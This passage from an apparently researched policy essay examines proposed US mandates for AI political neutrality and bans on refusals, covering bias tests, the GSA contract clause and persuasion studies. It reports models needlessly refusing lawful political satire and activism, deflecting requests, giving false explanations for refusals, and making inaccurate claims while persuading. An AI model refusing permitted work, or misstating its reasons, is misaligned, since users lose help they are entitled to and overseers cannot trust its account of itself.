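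If the Supreme Court held that those rules are the developer's own expression, a non-refusal mandate and a general neutrality mandate would probably both fail. The most promising option left would be a duty to carry labelled advertisements. If the Court held that only users have rights, the non-refusal mandate might survive.

Developers could also change the answer by changing their products. A developer that gave each candidate a labeled box for a statement that the model could not edit would be carrying finished messages, and the broadcasting rule would fit them. A developer that let adults replace its content rules with their own would come closer to the feeds that *Moody* did not rule on and have a weaker claim to be an editor. But if a campaign supplied only a few claims for an advertisement and the model worded them differently for each user, the developer would be helping to write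 the advertisement, and a no-censorship rule would have no fixed text to protect.

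## Whether political neutrality can be defined and measured

A neutrality mandate would need some other standard, because a court would have no candidate's script to compare with an assistant's answer. Developers and researchers have tried several, and the same assistant can do well on one and badly on another. Anthropic concedes that people disagree about what political bias is and how to test for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

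### Five possible tests

The simplest test of neutrality is whether an assistant declines the same share of requests from each party's supporters. Nobody has to judge the quality of the answers, but this means an assistant could pass even if it wrote a vivid speech for one Senate candidate and a dull one for her rival.

A regulator could instead compare how well an assistant helps with mirrored requests, which ask for the same thing on opposite sides of an issue. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it. Someone has to decide whether the two essays are equally good.

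In a test of equal approval, people who disagree about an issue rate the same answer. The answer passes if both groups approve of it about equally.

A rule against expressing opinions is closer to what many people mean by neutrality. Under this rule, an assistant may describe two candidates' health plans but may not say which is better. Compliance is fairly easy to check, but the rule misses slant that comes from the choice of facts, and an assistant that refused to discuss politics at all would satisfy it.

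A court could also judge an answer only by whether it is true, regardless of which side it helps, but that would not settle which health plan is better.

Researchers often look for a model's hidden opinions by giving it a political questionnaire. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test's 62 statements place a person on an economic scale and a social one. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format all shifted the scores considerably.

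A score near the centre could also come from a model that picked options at random, because Debevc and colleagues averaged over reordered answer options. A regulator who set a maximum distance from the centre could therefore certify a model that had ignored the questions.

### An illustration of the conflict

Suppose 100 supporters of the Senate candidate and 100 supporters of her rival each ask an assistant for a leaflet. Ten requests from her supporters and 30 from his rest on a false claim, such as that the opposing candidate missed a vote. Both groups then rate all 200 leaflets. People generally approve of 80% of the leaflets, but of only 40% of those that correct a claim from their own side. These numbers are invented.

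| What the assistant does | Corrections to her side / his side | False claims left standing | Approval from her side / his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every false claim | 10 / 30 | 0 | 78% / 74% |
| Corrects ten from each side | 10 / 10 | 20 | 78% / 78% |
| Corrects nothing | 0 / 0 | 40 | 80% / 80% |

An assistant that corrects every false claim applies the same rule to everyone, and this is the only policy that passes the accuracy test. But it corrects one politician's supporters three times as often as a rival's, and the first group likes it less. If it declined those requests instead, it would refuse 30% of the first group's requests and 10% of the second's.

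To make the same number of corrections on each side, the assistant has to let 20 false claims from his supporters stand or invent 20 objections to true claims from hers. If it let the false claims stand, it would fail a test of mirrored requests, because it would correct every false claim from her side but only a third of those from his. Correcting nothing passes the mirrored test and wins the most approval, but leaves false claims in 40 leaflets. The assistant never says which candidate is better under any of the three policies, so a rule against opinions would permit all three.

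The approval figures depend on the assumption that neither side notices when a leaflet repeats the other side's false claims. If people did notice, they would presumably rate those leaflets lower, and correcting nothing would look worse. But the corrections would still be unequal. A legislature would have to choose between treating the same kind of claim the same way and producing the same results for both parties. Under the first option, somebody would still have to rule on which claims were false.

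### Approval from people who disagree

The most developed version of the approval test comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They give each answer two scores between 0 and 1, one for the average approval of people on each side of the issue. They then consider only answers on the "Pareto frontier", where no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They define the neutral answer as the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between its two scores, and call this point "maximum equal approval". Using only the frontier rules out answers that both sides dislike equally, as they might a refusal.

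Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts. Some questions were neutral and others strongly partisan. Each question had eight answers. Five were the default answers of different models, and the researchers had GPT-5.4 write the other three, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 American participants, recruited online, each rated four answers without knowing where they came from.

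| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

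Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more. Grok's pleased both sides almost equally, but it was on the frontier for only 5% of the issues, because another answer usually pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side, which suggests that a balanced assistant need not drive partisans away.

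Some cases were harder than the average suggests. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that agreed with them. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Approval of the models' default answers also fell when the question was politically charged, so a regulator who tested assistants with polite survey questions would probably overestimate how much angry voters approve of the answers.

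This is a good way to compare two drafts of an answer, but a poor basis for penalties. A lawful answer could become unlawful within months because public opinion had moved. Somebody would also have to define the sides. Stray and colleagues defined them separately for each issue, and found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual division between liberals and conservatives.

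They also left out disputes about facts, which cause the conflict in the leaflet example. They suspect that an answer needing approval from both sides would tend to be accurate, but they have not tested this. They think the public needs some widely trusted assistants that are neutral, but accept that there are good arguments for others that advocate.

### Equal help for mirrored requests

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to opposing requests. The company considers Claude even-handed if it treats competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic has published such assessments of its models since February 2025 and later automated them to use thousands of prompts. According to Axios, the score also reflects how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Anthropic's results suggested that Claude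 Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as competing models.

A language model does the grading, and another model may grade differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's staff looked at the answers and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A campaign that asked for a speech and got a paragraph about the importance of debate would not consider that equal help. A statute would have to specify whether such an answer passes before anyone could calculate a score.

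Phan and colleagues apply a stricter test, which separately scores whether a model's rhetoric is even-handed and whether it really helps. They chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each subject. The same model graded the answers on both scores, checking the rhetoric against a list of 38 techniques that includes selective facts and unrepresentative examples. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, instead criticizing particular doctrines and movements. Someone who read only one of these answers might find it defensible.

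GPT-5.5 scored 38% for even rhetoric and 76% for help. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%. Phan and colleagues also ran both models on Anthropic's paired requests, where GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 91%. OpenAI could therefore truthfully advertise GPT-5.5 as 90% even-handed, while a critic could truthfully cite its 38% score for even rhetoric, which is on a different scale. A law requiring an assistant to be "at least 80% neutral" would have no clear meaning unless it named the test.

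Scores also vary between versions of one product. Of the leading developers' models that Phan and colleagues compared, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest combined score and Grok 4.3 had the lowest. Grok 4.3 also scored only 53% on Anthropic's pairs. A regulator who certified one version would therefore learn little about the next.

Developers can improve these scores with fairly little training data. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 training prompts to raise a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, from 21% to 62% for even rhetoric and from 52% to 95% for help. Its score on Anthropic's pairs, which were not used in training, rose from 82% to 98%. This is encouraging because it suggests the model learned something more general than how to pass one test.

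But the training also built in a particular definition of balance. A language model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer on each topic, and the training rewarded answers midway between them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the samples are lopsided, the trained model will be too. They used different models as graders in training and in the final evaluation, which reduces the risk that their model merely learned what one grader scores highly. However, no group of Democrats and Republicans checked whether the midpoint seemed fair.

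They also gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes. The models' rhetoric became more even, but help declined at about the same rate. A regulator who measured only symmetry would miss that decline.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes another approach. OpenAI gives ChatGPT realistic prompts and scores the answers for several kinds of bias it has seen in its models. An answer counts as more neutral the more it avoids them, whether or not a matching request from the other side would get equal help. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed less bias than its earlier models. The test excludes behaviour tied to web search, which relies on separate systems to find and choose sources. That is a large omission for elections, since a voter who asks what a candidate said last week needs an answer based on recent news.

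Stray and colleagues criticize developers' tests for being proprietary and opaque and for using no human raters. The criticism about secrecy is partly unfair to Anthropic, which published the prompt pairs that Phan and colleagues used. The lack of human raters is more serious, because a developer that grades its models with another model has no independent evidence that people on either political side would agree with the grades.

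### Refusals to criticise governments

The best evidence of politically uneven refusals concerns foreign governments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports an experiment in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked ten models from six developers to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

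The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. One Claude Sonnet model wrote flyers against President Trump and King Charles on all five attempts for each, but refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the false explanation that it could not criticise any political leader. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their refusals are unreliable.

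The averages conceal large differences between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% for the permissive places and 24% for the restrictive ones. All three would pass a test of equal refusal rates, even though GPT-5.2 refused far more often than the other two. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests to criticise permissive governments but 30% of the requests to criticise restrictive ones.

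Counting refusals also missed a difference in what the models wrote. When the Oversight Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models declined 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive governments. But when they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive governments. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the answers that gave this advice about restrictive governments, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Concern for a protester's safety is a sensible reason to give someone in Riyadh, but it makes less sense for a user in Australia, and the test requests came from an Australian address.

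The Oversight Board leaves open whether the models behaved this way because of training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture of them. Speech laws alone do not fully explain the behaviour. Taiwan protects free speech, yet the same Claude Sonnet model refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The experiment used only a few prompts, all in English, and reached the models through cloud services with the optional content filters off. People who use the consumer apps may see different refusal rates.

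### The same request with a different country

A request to criticise Xi differs in many ways from a request to criticise Trump, so other factors could explain the Oversight Board's result. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for more of these factors. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, grouped in sets. Within each set, only the names of two cities and the word for the government changed, which placed the request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

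Four models from Chinese developers refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in the democracy and 29% of those set in the invented place. Four models from American developers were uneven in the same way, though much less so, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise others and 33% of requests that only expressed a view. The gap appeared even when the proposed activity supported the government, so a test that compared only pro-government with anti-government requests would have missed much of it.

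When Liu and colleagues ran the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers were deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An American regulator who counted only explicit refusals would miss such deflections if an assistant answered one party's requests with advice to contact the election office.

A broader comparison by nationality was much less conclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider on political requests than on non-political requests of similar severity. But when Liu and colleagues reassigned the nationality labels in every possible way, 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models. They do not claim that Chinese regulation caused any of these refusals, because the models also differ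 in data, design and training. The experiment does establish that changing the country in an otherwise identical request changes the response.

### Whether a refusal is political

A model may still refuse requests unevenly for harmless reasons. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate censorship from caution. They built 3,600 prompts, half from tweets that the platform or a government had suppressed and half from topics sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. The seven models they tested, all now old, refused between about 20% and 63% of the prompts.

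Yadav and colleagues then replaced each prompt with a bland question about whether the model could answer questions on the same topics, and GPT-4o's refusals fell from 37% to 7%. They treat the remaining refusals as censorship, reasoning that the bland questions could do no harm. This is a reasonable way to find refusals that a topic alone triggers, but it cannot show that anybody meant to suppress the topic. The results by country are also hard to use, because Yadav and colleagues report that models refused most often in Chinese and Russian contexts and least often in American and French ones, but conclude that refusals do not differ across countries.

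Some unevenness probably comes from training text that developers did not choose for its politics. A study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence chatbots' answers about China, according to Fortune (2026). ChatGPT told the researchers in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that whether China is one depends on the definition. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. The July 2025 executive order covers only judgments that developers "intentionally encode", so a rule like it would not cover a slant that arose this way.

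These experiments show that refusals can depend on politics and that a careful experiment can detect this, but none compares how often assistants refuse Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues found a liberal lean in approval, and Phan and colleagues found uneven rhetoric in mirrored answers. These findings are better evidence of a slant between the American parties, but both depend on contestable definitions of balance.

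### What a court could apply

The method Liu and colleagues used could support a narrow legal duty for assistants to fulfil a lawful request for one candidate if they fulfil the same request for a rival. An agency would submit identical requests many times, changing only the names, and count how often the assistant declined or deflected. The duty resembles the equal opportunities rule, and enforcing it requires little judgment about what a fair answer would be. The Oversight Board's automated classifier agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on whether a model had refused, so the counting is reliable enough.

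The agency would have to choose requests that do not rest on a false premise when the candidate's name changes. "Write a thirty-second script urging people to vote for her" qualifies, but "explain why he missed the vote" does not if only one candidate missed it. The agency would also need far more than five attempts per candidate. If the true refusal rates were 10% and 20%, it would need about 200 attempts per candidate to have a good chance of detecting the difference. As with the equal opportunities rule, a developer could comply by declining such requests for every candidate. The duty also would not guarantee two equally good scripts.

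Accuracy could also support a duty, but only for claims a court can check, such as the date of an election or how a senator voted. The FTC's proposed policy is strongest on such claims, since it concerns distorted answers to "a factual question". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the FTC's premise about companies speculative but the Oversight Board's finding a real problem. These are different problems, and an accuracy rule would not help the user who was refused a flyer about Xi.

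A ban on expressing opinions would be nearly as easy to enforce, at least if it covered only recommendations about whom to vote for. But it would be a weak guarantee of neutrality, and it would prevent an assistant from giving a recommendation to people who ask for one.

Measures of equal quality of help and equal approval currently depend too much on the choice of grader or panel to support penalties. They could support disclosure if developers published the prompts, grading instructions, model version and sample answers along with the score. A score alone would be misleading, as GPT-5.5's 90% and 38% show. Questionnaire results are too unstable even for disclosure.

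Better evidence could change this assessment. The most useful study would apply all five tests to the same versions of the leading assistants, using requests that American voters and campaigns actually make. It would include web search and long conversations, which the existing tests mostly leave out. Democrats and Republicans would also check a sample of the automated grades to see whether the errors favoured one side. If the tests ranked the assistants in roughly the same order, a legislature could set a standard with some confidence. If the rankings differed, whether a developer had broken the law would depend on the choice of test.

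## What a ban on refusals would do to safety refusals

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a ban on refusals in a draft contract clause. Vendors would have had to license their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". A system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", a phrase that GSA did not define. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a law firm's analysis, attributes the wording to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It concludes that a vendor's guardrails could no longer have blocked lawful government tasks.

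The ban would not have helped the Senate candidate's aide, because it covered only government users, and federal law bars most federal employees from campaigning at work. But it is a rare example of a non-refusal mandate that has actually been drafted, and the contractors who would have had to comply explained in some detail why they thought it unworkable.

### Which refusals the draft reached

GSA's one exception was that the ban did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights" (the numerical values set during training). The draft clearly covered three of the four layers at which refusals arise (the system prompt, the filters and the usage policy), because a vendor can change these without altering the weights. If a vendor's terms of use conflicted with the clause, the clause prevailed.

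The effect on refusals that come from training was less clear. On one reading, vendors could leave them alone. But a developer often trains a model to refuse something because company policy calls for it, so the refusal is still "based on" that policy. The vendor might then have had to counteract the training, perhaps with a system prompt that told the model to comply.

The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to federal agencies, also raised a problem with future models in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*: developers cannot retrain models they have not yet trained. It asked whether developers would have to build future models without guardrails, or whether the government would stop buying models that had them.

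The exception also gave developers a reason to move safety refusals from filters into the model's weights, where they would have been legally safest. Mistakes are hardest to correct there, because a trained tendency is harder to inspect and slower to change than a filter, which engineers can test separately and adjust quickly.

Other parts of the draft suggest that GSA did want some guardrails. A vendor had to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially decreased these guardrails, and had to keep improving its detection of "illegal or prohibited content". The ban was also a default, since an agency and a vendor could agree to revise the paragraph containing it when the agency placed an order, but the vendor would have had to negotiate any exception.

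The Coalition for Government Procurement pointed out that all modern foundation models have built-in guardrails, such as those against giving instructions for weapons or encouraging self-harm. If GSA counted these as discretionary policies, vendors would have to remove them. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* raised the same concern. The Coalition suggested stating that the ban did not cover "legal, security, and essential safety safeguards".

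Civil rights groups objected for a different reason in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). A developer's restrictions sometimes reflect what it learned from testing. If a developer prohibits using its model to decide who qualifies for housing because it found those decisions biased or inaccurate, the restriction is useful information, and the groups thought a federal buyer should not override it. They also warned that private landlords, lenders and employers tend to copy the government's contract terms.

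The Coalition's wording would have preserved the most obvious guardrails, but "essential" is vague. OpenAI presents its limits on campaign messaging as a precaution while society adapts to AI. Under a mandate with the Coalition's exception, a judge would have to decide whether those limits were essential to safety, and that ruling would settle most of the cases campaigns care about.

### What GSA adopted instead

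On June 17 GSA published a revised draft without the ban. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA also dropped the licence for any lawful purpose. The new licence covered only the purposes in each contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. An agency would have bought the product with its existing refusals.

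The neutrality terms became stricter, however. A contractor now had to "ensure" that its model followed the Unbiased AI Principles, not just make "commercial efforts" to do so. Pullin and colleagues thought this could cause trouble for vendors whose models have built-in content moderation, and advised contractors to record government-related queries that a model declined. A vendor would no longer have broken the contract just by refusing, but might still have had to show that a refusal was not ideological.

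GSA issued a final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which changes an agency's purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it took effect on October 19. Neither Will's account nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) mentions a ban on refusals.

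The final clause also weakens the neutrality requirements. GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, along with most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology describes this as a better balance, but warns that officials with a political agenda could still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a vendor.

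The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may now suspend a model at any time. An agency that dislikes a model's refusals can therefore stop using it, but would need to rely on some other contract term to claim the vendor breached the contract. Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording could change again.

### Why "lawful" is a poor boundary

If a mandate covered only lawful requests, an assistant could still refuse to help with crimes, but it may not be able to tell which requests those are. The law mostly punishes what people do, and often depends on what they intended. Suppose a user asks for a realistic notice announcing that an election has moved to Wednesday. The user may be training poll workers to recognise fakes, writing a novel, or planning to send the notice to voters. The crime, if there is one, is usually sending the notice to deceive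 people. When the assistant receives the request, nobody has sent anything, and it cannot know what the user will do next.

A legislature would therefore have to specify whether "lawful" describes the request, the text or its likely use. If only the request had to be lawful, an assistant would have to do a great deal of preparatory work for people who later broke the law. If the likely use had to be lawful, the developer would again have to guess users' purposes, and a user who disagreed with the guess could sue.

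Laws also tend to lag behind technology. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that existing privacy and surveillance laws have many gaps, so a licence for any lawful purpose would permit some harmful uses because no legislature had considered them. It gives the example of inferring people's immigration status from the language they use, where they travel and the money they send abroad.

What is lawful also varies by country, so a duty to fulfil lawful requests would protect less political speech where the law is stricter. German courts treated the NPD's first election spot in 2019 as criminal incitement to hatred, though its slogan "Migration kills" would be protected speech in the United States. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so the duty would not help a Thai user who wanted a limerick mocking him.

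Supporters of a mandate can answer that filling gaps in the law is a job for elected legislators, who may have left something legal on purpose. This is a good answer for opinions, because American law deliberately protects a great deal of cruel and foolish political speech, and a developer that refuses to help with it is substituting its own judgment. The answer is weaker for deception and harassment, because legislators wrote many of those laws before software could produce thousands of convincing messages with little human work.

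### Four requests that a developer might refuse

Suppose the candidate's aide asks for a realistic video of the rival accepting an envelope of cash. Some states ban deceptive media of this kind, while others allow it if it is labeled. In those states, a non-refusal mandate could oblige the assistant to make the video and add the label, which anyone could crop out before posting. Where no such law applied, the rival might sue for defamation after the video had spread, though a clearly satirical video would probably be protected.

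False voting instructions are easier to prohibit. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures, and many states do. Federal law is less direct. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 under a Reconstruction-era law against conspiring to deprive people of their rights. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025, almost nine years after the posts, because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. An assistant cannot reliably decide in a few seconds whether such a message is illegal. But few people have a good reason to request false voting instructions, so a legislature could let assistants refuse all such requests with little harm.

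Incitement is much narrower in American law than in ordinary speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. It is therefore usually lawful to argue in general terms that violence against politicians is justified. An assistant under a non-refusal mandate would have to write a speech making that argument, and presumably to write it well.

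A threat against an election official can be a crime if the speaker was at least reckless about whether it would seem threatening, the standard the Supreme Court set in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Harassment that stops short of threats is harder to deal with. Five hundred insulting emails to a county clerk, each worded differently to seem to come from a different person, might contain no unlawful sentence. Harassment and stalking laws may cover the campaign as a whole, but an assistant that writes the emails in separate conversations sees only a few at a time. A developer that monitors accounts could notice the pattern and stop it, but a mandate that protected each lawful email would make that harder.

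### Mass personalised persuasion

The law hardly restricts a campaign that uses AI to argue with a million voters individually. Disclosure rules and limits on automated calls may apply, but the First Amendment strongly protects efforts to persuade people to vote for a candidate. OpenAI still forbids several versions of this use, and experiments published since 2025 suggest that some of this caution is justified.

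In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, they moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

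Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points, and no tailoring method added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message.

OpenAI bans both tailoring messages to groups of voters and running chatbots that talk to voters. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the second ban much more strongly than the first. They do not show that tailored campaign emails are harmless, since an assistant could still produce enormous numbers of them cheaply. But if a legislature wanted to let developers refuse some campaign work, it would have a stronger case for letting them refuse to run chatbots that talk to voters, whether or not those chatbots use personal data.

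About 16% of the models' claims were inaccurate across all conditions, but about 30% were inaccurate in the conditions that combined the most persuasive methods. Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors may instead be a by-product of making so many claims.

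In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to conversations of three to five rounds with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people moved towards the candidate they had liked less. The effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements, and about a third of the change lasted more than a month.

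*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the models were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. If a developer gave both parties equal access to the same persuasive model, voters might therefore hear more false claims from one side than the other.

In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The AI models' advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which suggests that they persuade better mainly because they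 make more claims than a person can type.

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last week before an election would still matter, because the effect would not have time to fade. But all these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and those in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Few voters would volunteer to discuss rail policy with a campaign's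 chatbot for 14 minutes, the median length in the debating experiments.

Supporters of a mandate can also cite these findings. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Requiring developers to offer persuasive campaign tools to both sides or to neither would meet that concern without forcing anyone to build such tools.

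Refusals by the leading developers also can't keep this technology away from a determined campaign. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The refusals mostly affect people who lack the skill or patience to train a model themselves.

### What a penalty does to a filter

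Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant receives 1,000,000 political requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A strict filter stops 900 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 9,990 legitimate ones. A looser filter stops 600 and wrongly refuses 999. Now suppose a law fines the developer $1,000 for each wrongful refusal.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 900 | 600 |
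| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 400 |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 9,990 | 999 |
| Wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| Fines | $9,990,000 | $999,000 |

The strict filter wrongly refuses only 1% of legitimate requests, but harmful requests are so rare that it still refuses eleven legitimate requests for every harmful one. A critic who looked only at the refused requests might conclude that the developer was careless or biased.

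The real imbalance may be larger. Anthropic's count of violations before the 2026 midterms implies, very roughly, 350 per million political conversations, though Anthropic could count only the violations it detected. If violations were that common, a filter with the strict setting's error rates would wrongly refuse about 32 people for every harmful request it stopped.

Loosening the filter saves the developer about $9 million in fines and helps 8,991 more legitimate users, but the assistant also answers 300 more harmful requests, about one for every 30 extra people helped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. The strict filter was much too strict if the 300 answers are insulting cartoons. But if they are false polling dates that each reach 1,000 voters, they could mislead 300,000 people, to spare about 9,000 users the trouble of rewording a request or trying another assistant.

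A flat fine for wrongful refusals doesn't reflect this difference. It also gives the developer no reason to stop at the looser setting, because a developer that switched the filter off would pay no fines and answer all 1,000 harmful requests. Only some other risk, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, would discourage the developer from switching it off.

The fine might instead lead a developer to spend some of the $9 million on a more accurate filter that wrongly refused fewer people without missing more harm. This is plausible in the long run, and competition already gives developers some reason to do it. But a better filter takes months to build and the setting can be changed in minutes, so a law that took effect shortly before an election would favour changing the setting.

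A mandate limited to political requests would also affect safety refusals that have nothing to do with politics. People who wanted something the assistant normally refuses would have a reason to describe it as campaign work. The developer would then have to judge whether the political purpose was genuine, and would risk a fine whenever it wrongly decided that it was not.

### How many refusals are needless

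Supporters of a mandate can reasonably reply that models already refuse too much. In the Oversight Board's experiment, models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks criticizing governments that tolerate criticism. A limerick about a prime minister poses little danger, so nearly all of those refusals were probably needless, and two of the ten models avoided them.

Other tests give lower figures. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused almost no requests for help with peaceful political activity in a foreign democracy. Neither experiment measured how often consumer apps, which may have their own filters and system prompts, needlessly refuse ordinary American users or campaigns. The Oversight Board also did not test whether the two models that refused nothing would have written false voting instructions. To tell whether a developer was too cautious or had merely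 chosen a different trade-off between needless refusals and harmful answers, a regulator would need both error rates for the same version of the model.

These results are a good reason to press developers to reduce refusals, but also to doubt that a broad mandate is necessary, since some developers have already reached a refusal rate of zero on ordinary political satire without one.

### Narrower rules

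A legislature could require a developer to tell users when it has refused a request and which rule it applied. The developer could keep its filter at the strict setting, but the 9,990 people wrongly refused would know that they had been refused and why, and could reword the request or go elsewhere. The notice should name only a category, such as "voting procedures", because a detailed explanation would help people evade the filter.

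The rule would work best for filters and closed accounts, where the developer has a record of what triggered the refusal. It would work badly for refusals that come from training, because the model's explanation may be false, as some of Claude's were in the Oversight Board's tests. For these refusals, a developer could honestly provide at most a notice that the model declined and a link to the published policy.

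A right of appeal would help people for whom rewording the request did not work. OpenAI already lets users appeal when it restricts their accounts. If 5% of people refused by the strict filter appealed, and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each case, the reviews would take about 90 hours per million requests. A large company could staff that. Engineers could also learn from the decisions which legitimate requests the filter keeps refusing, and so reduce its errors without relaxing it for everyone.

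The difficulty would be deciding appeals fast enough, since an appeal that takes two weeks is useless to a campaign with ten days left. A legislature could require a decision within one day for registered campaigns during the last 60 days before a general election. Commercial stations already have to consider each federal candidate's request for airtime individually and explain a refusal. However, reviewers would have to read some users' conversations, and a campaign might give up an appeal to keep its strategy private.

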